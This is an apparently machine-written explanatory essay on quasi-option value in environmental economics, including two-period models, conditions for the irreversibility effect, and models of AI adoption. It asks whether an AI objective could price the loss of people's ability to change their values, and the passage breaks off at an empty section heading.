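# Quasi-option value as an objective for AI: pricing the loss of people's ability to change their values

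## What is quasi-option value and how is it calculated?

Quasi-option value is a concept from environmental economics. It is the expected value of the better choice a decision-maker can make by delaying an irreversible action until more is known. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves it out because the analyst replaces each uncertain future benefit with its average and then checks whether the total is above zero.

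Two papers published in 1974 founded the subject. One of them, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied activities with uncertain environmental costs and showed that in certain important cases the uncertainty lowers the net benefit of going ahead. The standard case is a tract of wild land that its owner can develop this year or later, but that nobody can return to wilderness afterwards. The owner can predict the crops or the ore fairly well, but the value of the wild land is much harder to predict because it may hold species that no one has yet studied. According to Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, John Krutilla inspired Arrow and Fisher's work. Krutilla had argued in 1967 for public protection of places of natural beauty because markets give nobody a reason to provide them. Arrow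 and Fisher found a further reason for protection in the combination of irreversibility and learning.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion from a planning problem, a ring motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their expected values makes irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk. Linnemer (2026), in *Man of Merit*, recounts that Henry published theory through the 1970s while also making detailed studies of particular environmental decisions.

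In this literature, an action is irreversible if it makes a previously available option impossible or prohibitively expensive to choose. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, give the example of the geysers in Yellowstone National Park, which could supply steam for power stations. If a legislature protects the geysers, it forgoes that power but can later repeal the law and drill. Drilling is irreversible because drawing off the superheated water lowers the underground pressure until the eruptions stop.

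An AI system could also face decisions of this form. An AI's objective is the quantity its training or program leads it to maximise, and its value target is the set of values, preferences or rules its developers intend it to serve. Suppose a government asks such a system to draft a constitution's amendment rules, or to decide which minority-language schools to close. If no future majority can meet the amendment rules, or a language loses its last speakers, people may be unable to live by values they have come to hold. A value-change option is a change in values, or in the rules that express them, that people could still make and put into effect later. An AI that destroys such an option for a modest gain today may be making the forest developer's mistake, but only if a change in values can be treated like new information about a forest, which is far from obvious.

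### The two-period model

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the calculation in a model with two periods. In the first period, the decision-maker either acts (x₁ = 1) or holds off (x₁ = 0). Acting is irreversible, so x₁ = 1 forces x₂ = 1, but a decision-maker who holds off can still act in the second period. One relevant fact, θ, such as the value of the forest, is unknown at the start and becomes known between the periods. Welfare is u₁(x₁) in the first period and u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) in the second, already discounted to today. E is the probability-weighted average over the possible values of θ.

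Acting today has the expected worth

A = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)].

Nothing remains to decide after that, so it makes no difference to A whether the decision-maker expects to learn θ. It makes a great deal of difference to the worth of holding off, for which there are three candidate values:

V_N = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)]

V_P = u₁(0) + max{ E[u₂(0, 0, θ)], E[u₂(0, 1, θ)] }

V_L = u₁(0) + E[ max{ u₂(0, 0, θ), u₂(0, 1, θ) } ]

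V_N is the now-or-never value, where the decision-maker can act only today. V_P is the value without learning, where the decision-maker can also act in the second period but must make that choice with today's knowledge. V_L is the value with learning, where the decision-maker makes the second-period choice after learning θ.

To calculate V_P, the decision-maker averages each course's value over the possible states of the world and then picks the better course. V_L reverses the order, with the decision-maker picking the better course in each state and then averaging the results. Fisher and Krutilla use Jensen's inequality to show that V_L is never lower than V_P (the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, and taking a maximum is convex).

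Two differences follow:

QOV = V_L − V_P

SOV = V_P − V_N

Quasi-option value (QOV) is the value that learning adds to waiting. Traeger uses the term simple option value (SOV) for the value of being able to act later if nothing is learned in the meantime. Neither can be negative, because a decision-maker can ignore both the new information and the later opportunity.

The conventional test looks at net present value, NPV = A − V_N, and approves the action if this is positive. But a decision-maker who can wait and learn should compare A with V_L. Since V_L equals V_N + SOV + QOV,

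A − V_L = NPV − (QOV + SOV),

and acting today is right only if NPV exceeds QOV plus SOV. It is easy to forget the SOV in this rule and to treat QOV as the whole hurdle. A project worth doing today is often still worth doing next year, so whoever turns it down today gives up only what the delay costs, and SOV accounts for this.

The rule doesn't depend on risk aversion, because every term is a plain expected value. It assumes that new information will arrive whether or not anyone acts, and this assumption strongly affects when the argument favours caution.

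### A worked example

In one of Traeger's two examples, a project costs 1 and then pays either 4 or 0, with equal chance. Never doing it yields 0. The discount factor b, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit received a period later. Postponing the project delays both the cost and the payoff.

Acting today is worth −1 + ½·4 + ½·0 = 1. Never acting is worth V_N = 0, so the net present value is 1 and the project should go ahead under the conventional test.

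Now suppose the decision-maker waits but learns nothing. The same gamble is available next period, and its average gain of 1 is worth b today. So V_P = b, and SOV = b − 0 = b.

If the decision-maker learns the payoff while waiting, the project goes ahead only in the good case. The gain is 4 − 1 = 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the discounted expected gain is V_L = ½·3b = 3b/2. Quasi-option value is 3b/2 − b = b/2. This is the discounted expected saving from avoiding next period's cost of 1 in the half of cases where the project would have paid nothing.

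QOV plus SOV is 3b/2, which exceeds the net present value of 1 when b is above 2/3. At b = 0.9, waiting is worth 1.35 and acting today is worth 1. At b = 0.5, waiting is worth only 0.75, so the decision-maker should act at once, even though QOV is still 0.25.

A positive QOV therefore does not mean that waiting is the better choice. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) showed that the economist Myrick Freeman had confused QOV, which is never negative, with the net advantage of preservation over development, which can be. This led him to conclude that Arrow and Fisher were wrong about the sign of QOV. On Arrow and Fisher's account, irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, and the decision-maker then weighs the remaining benefits against the costs, so an irreversible action is not always a mistake.

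Waiting can be better in this example only because the cost is unrecoverable. Suppose a decision-maker who acts today could get the cost of 1 refunded next period if the payoff turns out to be 0. Acting today would then be worth 1 + b/2, which is more than the value of waiting, 3b/2, for every b below 1. The decision-maker would have no reason to wait, however uncertain the payoff.

Traeger also works the case with a good payoff of 2 and, as a variation, of 3/2. The three versions compare as follows.

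| Good payoff | NPV | SOV | QOV | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | b | b/2 | Wait if b is above 2/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | b/2 | Wait |
| 3/2 | −1/4 | 0 | b/4 | Wait |

In the last row, QOV has a different origin. The project looks bad on today's knowledge, so a decision-maker who expected to learn nothing would reject it permanently. Learning lets the decision-maker take it up later in the good state, which occurs half the time and brings a gain of ½, so QOV is b/4. QOV therefore includes the value of any news that could change the later choice, whether for or against the project, and not just the value of avoiding harm. It is zero if no possible news could change that choice.

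The few studies of QOV's size in practice vary widely in their results. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes an estimate by Bulte and colleagues (2002) for tropical forest in Costa Rica. Uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but it mattered considerably less than conventional valuation questions, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey by Corrigan and colleagues (2008) about cleaner water at Clear Lake, Iowa, the compensation that respondents implicitly required for deciding now, when they could have waited a year and learned more, was over 75% of their average willingness to pay. The survey had only 158 respondents, and this "commitment cost" is closely related to QOV but not identical to it.

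### Two other option values

The prefix "quasi" distinguishes Arrow and Fisher's concept from an older "option value" in environmental economics, which Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964. Someone who is unsure whether they will ever visit a certain park might pay more for guaranteed access than the average benefit they expect from visiting. Weisbrod's option value is this excess. Later research, summarised in Graham-Tomasi's *Quasi-Option Value* (1993), traced it to risk aversion, much like the amount people pay an insurer above their expected loss. Fisher and Krutilla note that option value can also be negative, because preservation has its own risks, such as flooding in a valley without a dam or a power shortage in the region.

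The decision-maker in Traeger's example cares only about averages, so Weisbrod's option value is zero, but QOV is still b/2. Likewise, an AI whose objective is a plain expected value would have no use for Weisbrod's option value but might still have a use for QOV.

The second neighbour comes from finance. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in a 1994 book on investment under uncertainty, treated the chance to invest as a call option, which is a right to buy an asset at a set price. Their option value is the gain from being able to invest now or later, with learning, over being able to invest only now or never:

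Dixit-Pindyck value = max{A, V_L} − max{A, V_N}.

With b = 0.9, the Dixit-Pindyck value is 1.35 − 1 = 0.35 and QOV is 0.45. With b = 0.5, the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero and QOV is 0.25. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the value of waiting minus the best that the decision-maker could have had anyway. QOV takes the waiting as given and measures only the part of its value that comes from learning.

Fisher, one of the founders of the field, argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that the two values are formally equivalent. In translating the Dixit-Pindyck model, Fisher replaced the value of never investing with V_P, then subtracted max{A, V_P} from max{A, V_L} and cancelled the A in each. The cancellation is valid only if waiting is better both with and without learning. It fails in Traeger's example at b = 0.9, because without learning, acting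 today is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.9. Mensink and Requate corrected the claim in 2005, and Traeger then worked out the general relation. The two values do coincide when SOV is zero and the net present value is zero or less, as in the second and third rows of the table.

The confusion persists in applied work. The OECD's chapter defines quasi-option value as the expected value of waiting minus the larger of the values of developing at once and preserving forever. When waiting is the best course, this is the Dixit-Pindyck value. In the example with b = 0.9, the OECD's formula gives 0.35 and Traeger's gives 0.45. An analyst using either formula would rightly advise waiting, but putting the OECD's figure into Traeger's rule would set the hurdle too low.

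### A value of information or a tax

Jon Conrad argued in 1980 that QOV, V_L − V_P, is the expected value of perfect information. Michael Hanemann showed that this needs a qualification, because QOV is the value of information to someone who has not acted in the first period, whether or not waiting was the best choice. For the unconditional value of information, the decision-maker chooses the best first step both with and without the prospect of learning, so it equals max{A, V_L} − max{A, V_P}.

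Fisher and Krutilla compare the value of the information with QOV in three cases. If waiting is best with or without learning, the two are equal. If acting at once is best either way, the information is worth nothing to the decision-maker, but QOV may still be positive, as in the example at b = 0.5. If learning changes the best first step from acting to waiting, as at b = 0.9, the information is worth 0.35, less than the QOV of 0.45. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, treats the two as distinct, with one bounding the other. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, points out that Conrad's numerical example showed no gap because Conrad had implicitly assumed that waiting was best both with and without learning.

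Arrow and Fisher themselves came at the idea through the price of acting. Imagine a planner who overlooks the prospect of learning and therefore compares A with V_P. What charge T on the irreversible action would lead this planner to the right decision? The charge has to make the planner's comparison match the correct one:

V_P − (A − T) = V_L − A.

A cancels, leaving T = V_L − V_P, which is again QOV. Fisher and Hanemann present this as a "shadow tax" on development, a charge that exists only in the planner's accounts. Fisher and Krutilla get the same result from a subsidy to preservation.

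In Dasgupta's version of the forest model, developing the forest brings a net benefit of B₀ today. Next period, developed land will yield a loss of L compared with forest with probability p, and a gain otherwise. On average, development looks worthwhile. If the forest could be restored at will, the planner should develop today whenever B₀ is above zero. Because it can't be restored, B₀ must exceed pL/(1 + r), where r is the discount rate. This threshold is the tax, which equals the probability of the loss multiplied by its size, discounted to today.

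The right size for such a tax depends on the mistake it corrects. QOV is enough for a planner who knows that the project could go ahead next year and forgets only that more will be known by then. A planner who thinks the choice is now or never also overlooks the chance to act next year, and needs a tax of QOV plus SOV. With b = 0.9, a tax of 0.45 leaves this planner with an apparent gain of 0.55 from acting, so the project wrongly goes ahead, while a tax of 1.35 stops it. A designer who wanted to build the tax into an AI's objective would likewise need to know what the rest of the objective already takes into account.

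A planner who computes V_L properly does not need to add a charge for QOV, because the charge corrects for leaving learning out of the analysis. Freeman had described QOV as a product of a well-structured decision analysis, not an input to it, and Fisher and Hanemann agreed. An analyst who has already allowed for learning and then lists QOV as another benefit of the forest, alongside timber and tourism, counts it twice. The OECD's chapter makes the same criticism of studies that treat QOV as a component of an environment's total economic value.

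The tax equals the conditional value of information when the choice is all or nothing and acting leaves nothing further to decide. If either condition fails, the two differ.

Graham-Tomasi's 1985 paper considers a planner who decides how much of a tract to develop, when each further hectare brings a smaller benefit. Suppose that developing a share q of the tract yields a benefit of zq − q²/2 in each of two periods, without discounting, and that z is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. A planner who ignores learning uses the average z of 0.5 and develops half the tract at once. A planner who will learn z before the second period knows that if z is 0.2, they will regret every hectare developed beyond a fifth of the tract. Developing slightly more today has a marginal benefit of 0.5 − q and an expected marginal regret of ½(q − 0.2). These are equal, at 0.1 each, when q = 0.4, so this planner develops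 40% of the tract at first.

The tax that reduces the first planner's development to 0.4 is therefore 0.1 per unit of land, or 0.04 in total. The value of the information is 0.045 for a planner who develops nothing at first, and 0.03 for one who takes the best first step in each case. These figures are not interchangeable, because the tax depends on the value of the flexibility lost by developing one more hectare, while the value of information is a difference between two totals. In 1985 Graham-Tomasi proposed calling the tax a "quasi-option tax" and keeping "quasi-option value" for the gain in net benefits. By 1993 Graham-Tomasi held instead that the tax is the proper meaning of quasi-option value, because it is more closely tied to the question of how much flexibility to keep.

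The other condition fails when acting also leaves something to decide later. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, consider an authority that must decide, over several periods, whether to control the pollution of a lake. Here doing nothing may be the irreversible step, because the lake may pass a threshold after which control comes too late. If the authority controls pollution and then learns that the lake was in no danger, or that future generations care little for it, it can let the pollution resume. New information has some value after either choice, so the right correction is the difference between the value of information if the authority controls pollution now and its value if it does not. In Arrow and Fisher's two-period case, the value of information after development is zero, so the difference reduces to V_L − V_P. In general,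 both values can be nonzero, and the correction can favour either intervention or restraint.

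## When does the prospect of learning justify keeping options open?

The irreversibility effect is the result that a decision-maker who expects better information later should keep more options open today. This has been proved only under certain conditions. When those conditions fail, the prospect of learning may not change today's choice, or may even favour the irreversible action.

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) compares two decision-makers who hold the same beliefs today but expect information of different quality before the second period. For a yes-or-no choice, better information doesn't change the value of acting, because acting leaves nothing to decide later, and it can only raise the value of waiting. So if waiting is right with poor information, it is also right with good information, whatever the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

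Most decisions are matters of degree, such as how much forest to clear or how many schools to close. The effect then needs more assumptions, as well as exact definitions of "better information" and "more options".

### The definitions and the condition

Let Y and Y′ be two sources of information about an unknown fact, such as a large and a small survey of what a forest is worth to people. Write π_Y for the probabilities that the decision-maker holds after seeing the result of Y. In Graham-Tomasi's 1993 chapter, Y is more informative than Y′ if

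E[φ(π_Y)] ≥ E[φ(π_Y′)] for every convex function φ.

Under either source, the average of the later beliefs equals today's belief, since nobody can expect to change their mind in a particular direction. The inequality therefore means that Y spreads the later beliefs more widely around the same average. A perfect source moves every probability to 0 or 1, and a useless source leaves them all unchanged. Equivalently, Y is more informative than Y′ if every decision-maker, whatever their payoffs, expects to do at least as well with Y as with Y′.

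For options, let x be the stock of undeveloped land, q the amount developed now, and s the unknown state of the world. Next period's stock is g(x, q, s), and Q is the set of choices that a given stock allows. Compare q with another choice, r. Graham-Tomasi calls q the more options-preserving of the two if, whatever the stock and the state of the world,

Q(g(x, r, s)) ⊆ Q(g(x, q, s)).

The planner could do anything after q that they could still do after r. The irreversibility effect holds if a more informative source always makes the best choice one that keeps more options open.

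Graham-Tomasi, building on Epstein, showed that the prospect of better information leads a planner to preserve more land if payoffs are concave in the preserved stock x and the marginal value of that stock, ∂V/∂x, is convex in the planner's beliefs π. Here V is the highest expected value obtainable from next period onwards. The planner clears land until the gain from clearing one more hectare equals the expected value of keeping it. Better information spreads out the planner's later beliefs, which raises the average of ∂V/∂x because it is convex in those beliefs. Keeping the last hectare is then worth more, so the planner clears less.

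The earlier example of the divisible tract satisfies the condition. The planner first develops a share q of the tract, and z, the value of development, is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. Let m be the planner's estimate of z in the second period. If m is above q, the planner develops more and has no regrets. If m is below q, the planner has developed too much and can't undo it, so having the last unit of land back would be worth q − m. The marginal value of undeveloped land is therefore max(0, q − m), which is convex in m. Suppose q = 0.4. If the planner learns nothing, m is 0.5 and the marginal value is zero. If the planner learns z, the marginal value is equally likely to be 0.2 or zero, so it averages 0.1.

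Graham-Tomasi proved the convexity for minerals, land and renewable stocks such as fish, assuming that the planner knows how the stock will evolve and is uncertain only about its value. So the proof does not cover a fishery with an unknown threshold below which the fish die out.

### News that cannot change the choice

The convex function in the tract example has a kink at m = q and is straight on either side. Spreading beliefs raises the function's average only if some possible news falls on each side of the kink. Epstein makes the same point about a planner who paves farmland for highways. If two reports would both lead the planner to pave more, or both to stop, merging them into one vaguer report does not affect today's decision.

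The project that costs 1 and pays 4 or 0 shows how demanding this condition is. It is worth doing whenever the probability of the good payoff exceeds ¼. Suppose that waiting brings a report that moves this probability from ½ to either 0.6 or 0.4. The project's expected gain is then 1.4 or 0.6, so the decision-maker goes ahead either way. Because the report is informative but doesn't change the choice, V_L is b(½·1.4 + ½·0.6) = b, the same as V_P, and QOV is zero.

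If an AI postpones closing a minority-language school to survey the parents, but no survey result would lead it to keep the school open, the delay has no quasi-option value (QOV). Likewise, an AI so confident in its value target that no evidence could alter its plans would calculate a QOV of zero for every delay, and the calculation would be correct given its beliefs.

### When better information favours less caution

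In the cases so far, today's choice affects the future only by limiting what the planner can do later. Many choices also change later payoffs directly, and better information can then weaken the case for keeping options open.

In Epstein's counterexample, a person spreads their wealth over three periods. Savings earn a safe return at first and an uncertain return afterwards, and the person may learn about the uncertain return before choosing how much to save in the second period. Money spent is gone, so saving keeps options open. Better information lets the person use savings more profitably, which is a reason to save more. It also means a given amount of savings can be expected to go further, which is a reason to spend more now. The balance depends on relative risk aversion, the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by 1%. Below 1, the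 prospect of better information increases saving. At 1 it has no effect, and above 1 it reduces saving, reversing the irreversibility effect.

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied when the prospect of scientific progress justifies consuming less now of a good that may prove toxic, where the damage depends on the amount accumulated over time. They found a similar tension. If society will learn how dangerous the good is, it can adjust its later consumption and expects to be better off, so it has less need for restraint today. But its later exposure will also vary more, depending on what it learns, which gives a prudent society a reason to consume less now. For a utility function v, risk aversion is −v″/v′ and prudence is −v‴/v″. Better information reduces consumption today only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion. This condition is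 also sufficient if the risk is small or has only two possible outcomes.

With constant relative risk aversion, the condition is again that the coefficient is at most 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates from 0.1 to 100, so even the direction of the effect is unsettled. In their numerical example with a coefficient of 0.5, going from no information to the best source they considered cuts initial consumption from 10 to 4. If society also cannot remove the accumulated toxin, initial consumption falls to less than 2. With a coefficient of 2, irreversibility and the reaction to better information push initial consumption in opposite directions, so it can fall or rise as information improves.

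In climate policy, the best-known case, the prospect of learning more later can justify smaller emissions cuts today. Many economists had taken Arrow and Fisher's result to mean that it justifies larger ones. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither Epstein's condition for larger cuts nor his condition for smaller ones. When they added learning and irreversibility to an empirical climate model, the prospect of learning made smaller cuts today optimal under most parameter values. This finding concerns only the adjustment for learning, so large cuts may still be right because the expected damage is large.

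*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, although the effect fails if people are reluctant to shift consumption between periods. It also gives a simpler sufficient condition for the effect, which is that the value of information rises with flexibility.

Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, found that more information can either raise or lower initial development when development is partly reversible, with the planner able to restore land at a fixed cost per unit. The restoration cost limits how much the planner can regret developing a unit. If restoring land in the tract example costs 0.05 per unit, the planner who expects to learn z develops 47.5% at first. This is much closer to the 50% that a planner who ignores learning develops than to the 40% that is right when restoration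 is impossible.

The effect can also reverse. Suppose that first-period development is worth more, q − q²/2, and that restoration costs 0.2 per unit. A planner who expects no news develops 80% of the tract and plans to restore a tenth of the tract later. A planner who will learn z develops about 87%, because there is an even chance that z will be 0.8 and no restoration will be needed.

A planner often does not know whether a change is reversible. Mäler shows that the best amount of development then lies between the best amounts for reversible and irreversible changes, and falls as irreversibility becomes more likely.

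### When waiting also closes options

All of this assumes that a decision-maker who waits can still act later. In *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, Viscusi (1985) concludes that a planner should invest less at first if the investment may be impossible to reduce later, and more if it may be impossible to increase later. If both may happen, the planner may need to invest either less or more at first. Climate policy has limits of both kinds. Gollier and colleagues cite Charles Kolstad's observation that a society cannot instantly get rid of its pollution-control equipment if it learns that the damage from pollution is low.

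Suppose an AI system advises a hospital on whether to operate on a tumour now or wait a month for a test result. The operation reduces the patient's health by 1 and brings a benefit of 4 or 0, with equal chance, depending on the type of tumour. These numbers match the earlier project, so at b = 0.9 operating now is worth 1 and waiting is worth 1.35. But the tumour may become inoperable during the month. If it stays operable with probability k, and the patient gets 0 otherwise, waiting is worth 1.35k, so the AI should recommend waiting if k is above 0.74. At k = 0.7, waiting is worth 0.945, so the surgeon should operate now, even though QOV is still 0.315.

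An AI that counted the options destroyed by operating but not by delay would value waiting at 1.35 and recommend it in every case, an error that would look like caution. The polluted lake studied by Fisher and Hanemann also requires comparing the options lost by acting with those lost by waiting.

### Learning only by acting

The assumption that information arrives whether or not anyone acts is even more important. Miller and Lad (1984) questioned it in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*. Graham-Tomasi illustrates their objection with oil under a wilderness, since nobody can find out how much oil there is without developing some of the land. Graham-Tomasi accepts that this undermines the usual results but adds that in many other cases conservation produces the knowledge, as when biologists study a standing forest. The irreversibility effect is stronger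 in those cases.

Suppose the payoff of the earlier project, which costs 1 and has a payoff of 4 or 0, becomes known only if someone carries the project out. A decision-maker who waits learns nothing, so V_L equals V_P, which is b, and QOV is zero. Acting today is worth 1 and waiting is worth b, so the decision-maker should act today whenever b is below 1. At b = 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9, compared with 1.35 when the decision-maker could learn the payoff by waiting.

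The value of information now favors acting. Suppose the good payoff is only 1.6, so that the project loses 0.2 on average, but a second, identical project will be available next period. Carrying out the first project reveals whether the second is worth doing. Half the time it is, for a gain of 0.6, so the information is worth 0.27 today at b = 0.9. Because this exceeds the expected loss of 0.2, the decision-maker should carry out the first project.

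A small trial can be better than either acting fully or waiting. Suppose the decision-maker in the earlier example, where the payoff is 4 or 0, carries out a tenth of the project now and the rest next period if the trial goes well. The trial is worth 0.1, and the remaining nine-tenths are worth 0.9 × 1.35 = 1.215. The total of 1.315 exceeds both the 1 from acting fully and the 0.9 from waiting. This works only if the project can be divided and the trial is informative about the whole.

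If more than one action would be informative, the decision-maker should prefer one that can be undone. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* applies this to people who doubt that emissions cause warming. Either raising or cutting emissions would provide evidence about what causes warming, but the effects of raising them are irreversible. Even a sceptic therefore has a reason to favour cuts as an experiment.

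### Models of AI adoption

Economists have reached opposite conclusions about the pace of AI adoption largely because they disagree about how society will learn of its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns as time passes. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous and damage every sector using it, and some of those sectors may be unable to switch back. Their example is the use of language models in secondary schools, which schools may be unable to reverse even after teachers see that it harms students' learning. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that one will ever happen, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology.

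Let O and N be the productivity of the old and new technologies, which grow at rates g_O and g_N. In a given sector the new technology produces αN and, after a disaster, does damage δN, where δ is at least α. The probability that a disaster will ever come is currently μ, its arrival rate if it is coming is λ, the probability that the sector cannot switch back is η, and the discount rate is ρ. A planner who is indifferent to risk should adopt the technology in that sector when

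αN − O > μλη [ O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g_N) ].

The left side is the immediate gain in output. The right side is the chance per unit of time of becoming trapped, multiplied by the loss from being trapped. If the sector can always switch back, η is zero and the planner should adopt the new technology as soon as it is more productive. Otherwise the planner should adopt it gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Under weak conditions, adoption should speed up only once society is fairly sure that no disaster will happen.

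Faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption. With ρ at 5%, raising g_N from 3% to 4% halves ρ − g_N, which doubles the last term, the loss from continuing damage. A higher g_N also makes the new technology more attractive sooner, but this can outweigh the extra risk only over short horizons. Acemoglu and Lensman find that private firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Taxes that differ by sector can correct this. A government that cannot set such taxes can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

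Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and assumes instead that harms become apparent only when AI is used. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Gans has in mind harms such as misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. In Gans's model, if AI is harmful, the probability of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

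Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3, with b = 0.9. A planner who ignores learning adopts AI only if the probability of harm, μ, is below 1/3. If adoption is reversible, the planner can adopt AI fully, find out whether it is harmful, and stop if it is. This is worth 1 − 3μ + 0.9(1 − μ), which is positive for any μ below about 0.49. A planner may therefore be right to adopt AI at once even if they expect it to do more harm than good.

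If adoption is irreversible, learning is in tension with caution. In this example, at μ = 1/3, adopting AI fully and never adopting it are both worth zero. Adopting it in half the economy is worth 0.15, because the planner may discover the harm while the other half is still without AI. More generally, Gans finds that full, partial or no adoption can be best, depending on how likely harm is. The published version (2025) keeps the main conclusion that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible.

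Neither assumption about learning fits every harm. Schools are a hard case because teachers may discover the damage only through use, and use may be difficult to reverse. Gans's result for irreversible adoption suggests limiting the introduction to some schools, provided that the others remain free to refuse.

Two models from 2026 address narrower questions of timing, one for firms that use AI and one for AI developers. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) considers a firm that can deploy AI, run a pilot or wait. Rapid progress makes AI more valuable to the firm but also gives the firm more reason to delay an irreversible commitment, since a better system may soon be available. A pilot lets the firm build its ability to use AI in the meantime.

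*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when an AI developer should schedule an extra period of safety research of fixed length. Research done early protects more of the later development. But stronger models may make the research more productive, and some of what researchers learn about weak models may not apply to strong ones. If half the knowledge still applies after each unit gain in capability, only a quarter applies after two. Doing the research first is best if it is equally productive at every stage and all of its results carry over. Otherwise the developer has to weigh the benefit of later, more useful research against the risk of developing without its protection until then.

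## Can a future change of values be treated like new information?

In the models so far, the unknown θ is a fact, such as the worth of a forest, and people's preferences stay the same while they learn it. With a value-change option, the unknown is what people will come to want. Mathematically, θ can stand for these later preferences with no change to the formulas. But the value with learning, V_L, then assumes that people will choose by their new preferences, and it also measures the result by those preferences, on the same scale as the old ones. Both steps need a justification that isn't needed when people only learn a fact.

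### A stock that people can only run down

Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, made this substitution for a nonrenewable resource such as oil. People get utility u(c) from consuming at rate c, and each further unit adds less than the one before. At a random date their tastes change once and for all. Utility becomes (1 + α)u(c) with probability q, or (1 − β)u(c) with probability 1 − q. Beltratti and colleagues say the change could come from a new generation with different tastes or from the discovery that the resource has a medical use, and the mathematics is the same for both.

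The average multiplier after the change is

Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β).

If Γ = 1, which Beltratti and colleagues call symmetric uncertainty, the best rate of consumption is always the same as it would be if tastes never changed. The chance that later people will care more about the resource is then no reason to conserve it, because the chance that they will care less exactly offsets it.

Suppose utility is the square root of consumption, the stock is 1, and people consume today and in two later periods, without discounting. The later generation does best to split what remains equally between its two periods, whatever the multiplier is. If the multiplier is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5, today's generation should use a third of the stock, just as it would with fixed tastes. If the multiplier is equally likely to be 1.5 or 1, Γ is 1.25 and today's share falls to 24%.

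Beltratti and colleagues attribute the result to attitudes to risk, since their planner dislikes variation in consumption but is neutral about variation in preferences. This can't be the whole explanation, because Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting also works for a planner who is neutral about risk. The result also depends on the later generation using the stock at the same rate whatever its tastes turn out to be. No decision depends on learning those tastes, so quasi-option value is zero.

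QOV is zero even when Γ is 1.25. Today's generation conserves more in that case because it expects the stock to matter more on average, and it would do the same if it knew for certain that the multiplier would be 1.25. Some of the case for leaving options to later generations may likewise rest on a forecast of what they will want, and that part would hold even if nobody expected to learn anything.

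An earlier discussion paper, *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992), found that uncertainty about future preferences can provide powerful motives for conservation, in some conditions equivalent to a lower discount rate. The 1998 result shows that when only consumption matters, such a motive arises only if tastes are expected to strengthen. Beltratti and colleagues also say that Arrow and Fisher's model needs an asymmetry in the possible outcomes. This seems to conflict with Traeger's example of a project that costs 1 and pays 2 or 0, which has a QOV of b/2 even though its possible gain and loss are equal.

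### When people value the stock itself

The conclusion changes if people also value what they leave untouched, such as a standing forest. Suppose that a forest is equally likely to be worth 1.5 or 0.5 to the next generation, and that its timber is worth 1 whenever anyone fells it. Waiting is worth ½·1.5 + ½·1 = 1.25, because the next generation will fell the forest only if it values the standing forest at 0.5. If the next generation had to choose without learning which value it holds, waiting would be worth 1, so QOV is 0.25. The uncertainty about tastes is as symmetric as before, but the later choice now depends on those tastes.

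In Beltratti and colleagues' version, people get utility v(S) from the stock S in addition to u(c), and only v changes. They stop consuming when the worth of a first unit consumed, u′(0), equals the lasting benefit of keeping it. With a discount rate δ, this means

δu′(0) = v′(S).

For example, let δ be 5%, u′(0) be 1 and v′(S) be 1/S. With present tastes, the stock settles at 20. If people come to value it 1.5 times as much, they stop running it down at 30, and if they come to value it half as much, they run it down to 10. Beltratti and colleagues prove that before the change, the stock settles between the two later levels. It may settle above or below 20, and it settles below if tastes are unlikely enough to strengthen.

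They could not determine the effect of symmetric uncertainty here, but they conjecture that it favours conservation. Consumption is worth the same whatever happens to v, so a generation that turns out not to care for the forest can still use the timber. Calculations support this in one limiting case, where a unit consumed is worth 1 however fast people consume. If the change has a 5% chance of arriving each year and is equally likely to raise or lower the value of the stock by half, the stock settles at about 23.3 before the change, compared with 20 if people had to fix their later policy in advance. This irreversibility effect comes from a change of taste alone, and it is weaker if consuming a surplus quickly wastes some of its worth.

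A change of values can produce quasi-option value if it alters what people would do. For an AI's purposes, that means a change in what people would give up for a language, a forest or a right, not a general rise in how much they care about everything.

### Preference for flexibility

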